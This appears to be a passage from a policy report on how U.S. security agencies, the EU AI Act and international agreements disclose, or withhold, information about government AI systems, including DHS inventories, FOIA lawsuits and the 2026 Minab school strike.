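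FOIA Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The National Security Act makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 is broader. It says that no other law requires the NSA to disclose "any information with respect to the activities thereof". The agency does not have to show that disclosure would cause damage, and almost any line of an NSA inventory would count as information about its activities. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the answer would itself reveal exempt information.

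Judges decide most of these cases on written declarations from agency officials. FOIA requires judges to review the agency's decision afresh and allows them to read the documents in private. But in national-security cases they give the declarations substantial weight and generally accept a prediction of harm if it is logical or plausible. A requester can defeat an exemption by showing that the government has already officially released the same information, but the earlier release must be equally specific. An NSA director's speech about the benefits of AI therefore doesn't oblige the agency to release a study on the subject.

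The rule that helps requesters most is that agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In principle, this requires agencies to review an inventory field by field. Any inventories that agencies compiled under the rescinded 2024 framework are still agency records, so people can request them. The NSA would probably redact nearly all of its inventory. A request to the Defense Department's ordinary components is more likely to succeed because no statute as broad as the NSA's covers them.

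### The ACLU and EPIC lawsuits

The ACLU has used FOIA to seek records of intelligence agencies' AI since March 2021, when it asked what types of tools they were deploying and under what rules. Its next request, *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (2024), dated 7 March, was narrower. It asked the NSA, the Defense Department's inspector general and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for recently completed studies of the NSA's use of AI, which would show how far the agency's internal checks had progressed.

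In April 2024 the ACLU sued the NSA and the Defense Department in federal court in New York for AI records. It argued that the NSA had talked publicly about its AI and promised transparency but had not released the records, according to FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*. On its page about the case, last updated on 13 May 2024, the ACLU (2024) describes the suit as ongoing.

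The ACLU's earlier suits show some of the obstacles. In 2006 it sued for records of the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, and the government responded with sweeping claims of exemption, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *ACLU v. Department of Justice (NSA FOIA)*. In May 2013 it requested records on surveillance of foreigners abroad, and by the end of December it had sued for those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. NSA*.

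EPIC had more success against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended policy and ran no intelligence systems. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its first year, the commission received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, all closed to the public. EPIC requested its records, received none, and sued in September 2019.

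Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that the commission was an agency subject to FOIA. The commission then argued that it could not also be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to open their meetings and publish their records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) rejected that argument on 1 June 2020. It treated FOIA as a duty to release past documents on request, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act as a duty to publish records while the work is under way.

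The commission made fourteen releases to EPIC between January 2020 and February 2021. They included emails, working-group papers and an internal report on China that describes mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. The commission approved its final report in March 2021, after a series of public meetings, and it settled with EPIC that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

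The rulings would not help much in a suit for the NSA's inventory, because they depended on what kind of body the commission was and left the exemptions unchanged. They established that a group advising on AI and national security could not shut out the public merely because of its subject. Such a group could still redact particular passages, as the commission did.

### What the agencies publish instead

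Intelligence agencies have published more about their principles for AI than about their use of it. In 2020 the Director of National Intelligence issued ethical principles that promise the public appropriate transparency within the limits of security, along with a framework to help staff apply them. The framework consists largely of questions about a system's purpose, biases, testing and need for human judgment, and it does not identify which systems staff have assessed. Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution* describes it as a "living guide" more than a rigid checklist. Toomey noted that transparency was one of its core principles and that there was "almost nothing to show for it".

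The Defense Department has published more. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, and in 2022 it published a strategy for putting them into practice. One of the principles, traceability, calls for auditable methods and documentation. Central Command's answers about al-Rawi are hard to reconcile with that principle.

The department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is more concrete. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before deployment. These requirements are public, but the directive does not require the department to disclose which weapons have passed review. NSPM-11 gave the Defense Secretary until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and requires a review every year. The defense authorization act for fiscal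 2024 requires the department to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any change, so they should learn of a revision even if the department does not publicize it.

Congress required the Defense Department to produce an initial inventory of AI projects in 2021. The Navy had 215 projects, the Air Force 80 and the Marine Corps 33, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). The count left out classified projects and those paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, which the department could not yet track in enough detail.

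In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, criticized the department for having no overall plan to complete the inventory. GAO later closed its recommendation to develop one because the department had drawn up a roadmap, not because the inventory was finished. Another recommendation, on who is responsible for what in the department's AI work, was still open in 2025. The audit was itself only partly disclosed. GAO gave the department a sensitive version in February 2022 and a month later published one without the details the department considered sensitive.

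The count of operations and maintenance spending had a gap because the department did not have the figures, not because it was protecting secrets. This weakens the argument from internal accountability, at least as of 2022, because commanders and committees cannot oversee projects that nobody has counted.

Other reports to Congress cover particular kinds of AI or harm. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and an older law requires an annual report on civilian casualties. Both can omit Maven. It is not an autonomous weapon, because it recommends targets to people and does not fire on those targets itself, and the casualty report need not mention the planners' software.

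### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. Outsiders have established much about the attack. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll above 175. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, authenticated video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only warring party known to have Tomahawks. Satellite images described by Just Security show that the school had been fenced off from a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base between 2013 and 2016.

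The military's use of AI in the campaign is also public. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. None of this establishes that Maven selected the school.

The only evidence on that question comes from press accounts based on mostly unnamed sources. In March, sources told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public evidence of the school, errors that AI would have been less likely to make. In July, CNN's sources said that officials had ignored the targeting platform's repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In October, according to EconoTimes's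 summary of a Bloomberg report, people involved in the military's internal review said that Maven had recommended the site from records that still labeled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. They added that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date but differ over what the software did with it. Bloomberg's sources seem better placed to know, because Albergotti's sources were partly describing how the military normally chooses targets. Even in Bloomberg's account, Maven informed a human decision and did not order the attack. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By November the company was emphasizing civilian protection in its pitch to Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

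The Defense Department holds the evidence that could settle the matter. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role, citing the pending investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In June, Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account, and the department replied that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

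In these replies, the department's stated reason for not giving an account was that the investigation had not finished, which can justify a delay but not permanent secrecy. It did not argue that an account would expose a source or help Iran evade Maven. An inventory would have listed Maven, which officials had already acknowledged using, but it would not have shown whether Maven recommended the school, what date the record on the screen carried, whether a warning appeared beside it or how long anyone spent checking. The department could answer all of these open questions in an incident report with the intelligence sources removed.

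## What partial disclosure has shown in the United States and abroad

Since 2022, the Department of Homeland Security has published lists of the AI it uses. The lists omit its intelligence offices and national security systems, but they are still the closest any American security agency has come to testing public inventories.

### The 2024 and 2026 inventories compared

DHS explained its disclosure choices most fully in December 2024. In *AI at DHS*, a companion to that year's inventory, the department's chief AI officer reported that staff had reviewed sensitive uses previously left off the list and decided they could release at least some information about every use OMB's rules covered (Hysen, 2024). DHS therefore withheld details but no whole entries.

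The next full inventory came out in January 2026. The table compares Hysen's figures with those in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The Biden administration called high-impact uses "safety- or rights-impacting".

| | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active uses | 158 | 205 |
| Rated high-impact | 39 | 51 |
| Presumed high-impact, then exempted by DHS | 27 | 46 |
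| Safeguards on deployed high-impact uses | Complete for 24 of 29 | Unfinished for some tools already in the field |

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rated about a quarter of its active AI uses high-impact in both inventories. The number of uses it exempted grew by 70 percent, while the whole inventory grew by 30 percent. Most of the growth came from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose total nearly doubled to 51 uses. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reported 83 uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

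In 2024 OMB gave five deployed tools up to a year longer to meet the safeguards. Two of them searched social media for information about people CBP was already investigating. Hysen issued no waivers. For the newer round, OMB told agencies to complete the safeguards by 3 April 2026 or stop using the tool. By the time DHS posted its update in July, it had filled in most of the missing safeguard fields, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). FedScoop's accounts of the two 2026 versions give no count of waivers, extensions or withheld entries.

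### When a human checks the output

DHS usually justifies an exemption by arguing that the software only supports an officer's decision and is not, in OMB's phrase, "a principal basis" for it. Just Security reads the phrase as covering any important factor, even one that isn't decisive. In early 2025, it objected that DHS seemed to treat human review as enough to exempt a tool.

Hysen classified Hurricane Score, an ICE model that rated from one to five the risk that someone released from detention would abscond, as rights-impacting even though officers weighed it with many other factors. He decided that border surveillance towers were not rights-impacting, because their AI only distinguishes people from similar shapes and agents check every alert. That seems reasonable, since a false alert mostly wastes an agent's time.

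The same reasoning is less convincing for ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from warrants and other records. DHS exempted it because, it said, the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", which officers then verify. But officers use those addresses to decide which homes to visit. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, cites 404 Media's reporting on ELITE in describing an ICE app that maps "potential deportation targets" in an area, and calls the human-review defense a fallacy. Whether it is depends on how often officers reject the software's output, a figure the inventory doesn't include.

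Some consequential software is never subject to this test. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether to detain people after an immigration arrest, but Hysen left it off the inventory because it follows human-written rules and does not learn from data, so it did not meet OMB's definition of AI.

### Mobile Fortify, from entry to consequence

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people in the field. An officer photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document. CBP's systems compare the image with government records and send back possible matches with biographical details.

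ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025. The public learned of it five weeks later, when Joseph Cox reported on leaked emails in 404 Media. That November, a coalition of advocacy groups complained in a letter posted by EPIC (2025) that ICE had not assessed the app's effects on privacy. A preliminary DHS review had found that the app needed such an assessment, but privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing paperwork was enough.

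DHS listed ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, in its AI inventory in January 2026, eight months after officers started using it. The inventory was the first official confirmation that NEC supplies the technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. ICE's entry, *Mobile Fortify*, also disclosed a fact that had not leaked, that ICE had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, which belong to CBP. The entry marked every safeguard as in progress, including "pre-deployment testing" and a way for people to contest a match, although the app was already in use.

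This disclosure was especially useful because ICE confirmed in writing that the safeguards were unfinished, which critics had previously had to infer. Members of Congress have since sought to restrict the app, and Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition* quotes Representative Yvette Clarke calling the technology "untested."

The app stayed in use. When asked about monitoring for harm, ICE wrote in the updated entry that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gave no results or error rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). DHS also did not explain what happened between the April deadline and the July posting. Cox's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) reported that ICE planned to give a face-recognition app for checking immigration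 status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

### Missing, late and wrong entries

Auditors found errors in the inventories early. In February 2024, GAO reported that one of the two cybersecurity uses on DHS's list was not AI, and that the department did not check whether its entries were AI. GAO also told fifteen other civilian agencies to add missing information and bring their data into line with OMB's guidance.

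Omissions are harder to find, and outsiders have mostly needed internal records to find them. DHS's inspector general found 66 uses on the department's internal list that the department had left off its public list without formal justification, according to EconoTimes. Advocacy groups that sued under FOIA obtained records showing that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*. The ICE comparison predates the fuller inventory of December 2024, so it is better evidence of past omissions than of current ones.

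Inventories can omit basic facts about the uses they list. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that 63 percent of entries in the 2024 inventory did not indicate whether the AI used personal information, though most of these entries were for new or retired projects.

By comparing the January and July 2026 versions, FedScoop found several unexplained changes:

- CBP lowered the rating of a tool that travelers use to verify their identity, and erased the safeguard information it had already supplied.
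- ICE moved a license-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a tool from the safeguards. It deleted those fields too.
- ICE gave June 2025 as the start date of a translation tool for immigration interviews that it had listed in January as not yet deployed.

The revisions also included an improvement. The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

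GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. The findings differ partly because GAO checked whether the information was present, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could use it to judge a system's risks. For example, an agency can complete the field on monitoring without disclosing any results.

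### Fewer checks inside the department

In 2024 DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties helped review which AI uses were high-impact. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's staff, accusing it of obstructing immigration enforcement. Advocacy groups sued, and DHS then said it would keep performing the duties Congress assigned to the office, with far fewer people. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describes the department's watchdogs as "sidelined" while use of the biometric app Mobile Fortify spread.

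A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 weakens the rules further. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the directive keeps a ban on improper large-scale monitoring but lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, has no expiration date and requires no notice to Congress or the public. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's safeguards still apply, but any protections DHS had promised beyond them can be waived.

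### Whether publication did harm or changed anything

DHS has named its social-media search tools, its border towers and the supplier of its face recognition. No public audit or official account appears to attribute a security failure to any of these disclosures. The absence of reported failures does not prove that a full inventory would be safe, because officials might keep a failure secret and the most sensitive systems were never listed. But it is evidence against the claim that naming a surveillance tool is dangerous in itself. The Justice Department has also published law-enforcement uses with some details removed, and says it prefers partial release to withholding a whole entry (DOJ, 2025).

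The clearest change in practice was at the border towers, where Hysen ordered CBP to apply the safeguards "because of the significant public interest", even though he had exempted the towers. OMB's rules also changed practice for Hurricane Score by requiring a review, which found that ICE had not tested the model enough for bias. Hysen's team then ran tests and reported no meaningful difference in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin.

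Mackler describes another flaw that those tests did not address. The model's inputs included how closely ICE was already monitoring a person, so stricter supervision could raise the person's score, which could then be used to justify even stricter supervision. ICE retired Hurricane Score in 2026 without a public explanation. Publicity may have contributed, but a Brookings Institution researcher guessed that the tool hadn't worked as intended.

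People flagged by civilian tools also face the lack of notice that Toomey criticized in NSM-25. The immigration service uses software to select asylum applications for extra scrutiny. According to the FOIA records Mackler cites, applicants are not told when it flags them, and officers need special permission to raise its findings in an interview.

### Two kinds of secrecy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts some security systems entirely and places others in a register that only regulators can read.

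Article 2(3) does the first. The Act does not apply to AI that organizations market, deploy or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the operator is a public body or a company. The important word for dual-use systems is "exclusively", which the Act's introductory recital 24 explains. Take a face-recognition tool:

- If a company sells it only to an intelligence service, the Act does not apply.
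- If the company sells it to the intelligence service and the police, the company must comply.
- If the police borrow a tool built for the intelligence service, even temporarily, they must make sure that it complies.
- If the intelligence service adopts a tool built for the police, its own national-security use is exempt.

In the United States, a tool can drop out of the civilian inventory if it becomes part of a national security system. In Europe, a national security tool comes under the law if it also has a second purpose, such as policing, so the European exemption is narrower for shared systems. But each government still decides in the first instance what counts as national security, and exempt systems are not listed on any EU register where someone might question that decision.

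The European Commission's 2021 draft excluded only military AI. National governments added an exclusion for national security during negotiations in the Council, where they jointly amend EU legislation. France pushed especially hard for this, according to Investigate Europe, a journalists' group that examined records of the closed talks. The governments argued that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state.

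Civil-liberties groups such as European Digital Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law answer that the treaty does not require a blanket exclusion. They cite a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that invoking national security does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. That ruling helps their case more when a government imposes duties on private companies, as in the telephone-data cases before the court, than when an intelligence service builds and runs its own system.

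The EU AI Act requires providers of most high-risk AI systems to register them in a public EU database, and public bodies to register their use of them. Under Article 49(4), registrations for high-risk biometric, police, migration, asylum and border systems that remain under the Act go into a secure section of the database. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise those uses, generally data-protection regulators, can access it.

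The secret entry is also shorter. It lists the provider, the purpose, the status and the countries where the system is available, but omits the description of the system's data and operating logic. Police and border agencies do not have to add the summary of their fundamental-rights assessment that other public bodies provide. Regulators can demand fuller documentation separately, so they are not limited to what the entry contains.

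The public would thus learn less about a European equivalent of Mobile Fortify than DHS published about the original, but an outside regulator would have a record of it and the power to investigate. DHS's experience suggests that public disclosure and outside oversight both matter. Journalists and advocates used the public entry to show that safeguards were unfinished, but nobody outside the department had the power to make ICE finish them before it used the app.

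The register will take longer to produce evidence. The Act's main duties for high-risk uses in these areas were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review. As adopted, the Act already gave the EU's large border and migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply. The delay does not affect the exclusion in Article 2(3), which has no end date.

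### Who sees what under the military AI agreements

International texts on military AI provide for much less disclosure than either the DHS inventory or the EU register. None requires a government to list its systems, and none is legally binding.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Under its most specific transparency provision, a military's own relevant personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data, design procedures and documentation behind its AI. Operators should know a system's capabilities and limits. Endorsing states also undertake to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the declaration, which leaves each state to decide what the public sees. The State Department listed 58 endorsers in late 2024, including the United States but not China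 or Russia.

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague the same month. The documents have become somewhat more specific as the major powers have dropped out:

| Summit document | Who should see what | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | States should exchange knowledge and good practice | United States and China endorsed it; the hosts did not invite Russia |
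| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Military personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace an AI system's outputs | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| Outcome document, A Coruña, 2026 | States should share information on national oversight, where security allows | 35 of 85 states attending, without the United States or China |

The count for A Coruña comes from Reuters. A government that shares information about oversight could tell another government which office approves its targeting systems and how it tests them, without necessarily revealing that a particular system exists. The public has no right to see what the governments exchange.

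The UN General Assembly has reached more states, but with even weaker provisions. Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2 with Russia opposed, affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked governments for their views. The UN publishes the replies, so anyone can read a government's policy, but a government can reply without naming any of its systems.

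A parallel set of UN General Assembly resolutions deals with autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the first, in 2023. In November 2025, it voted against a new one that called for work toward completing the elements of a possible agreement on such weapons. Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea also voted against it in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where 156 states voted in favor.

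Russia opposes a new treaty and maintains that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States has also resisted a treaty, preferring national policies and, under Biden, voluntary commitments. China abstained on the 2023 resolution. It has expressed support for banning some autonomous weapons, but it defines the unacceptable ones as those that are fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started and able to evolve on their own. A ban that narrow might cover few weapons anyone plans to build.

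More than 120 states favor a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with Austria, Costa Rica, Mexico and the Philippines among the most active. Most of their proposals would prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and restrict the rest. States could check one another's compliance only if the treaty also required reports or inspections. Inspection is difficult because an operator may be able to use software to switch a weapon from human control to autonomy without visibly changing it.
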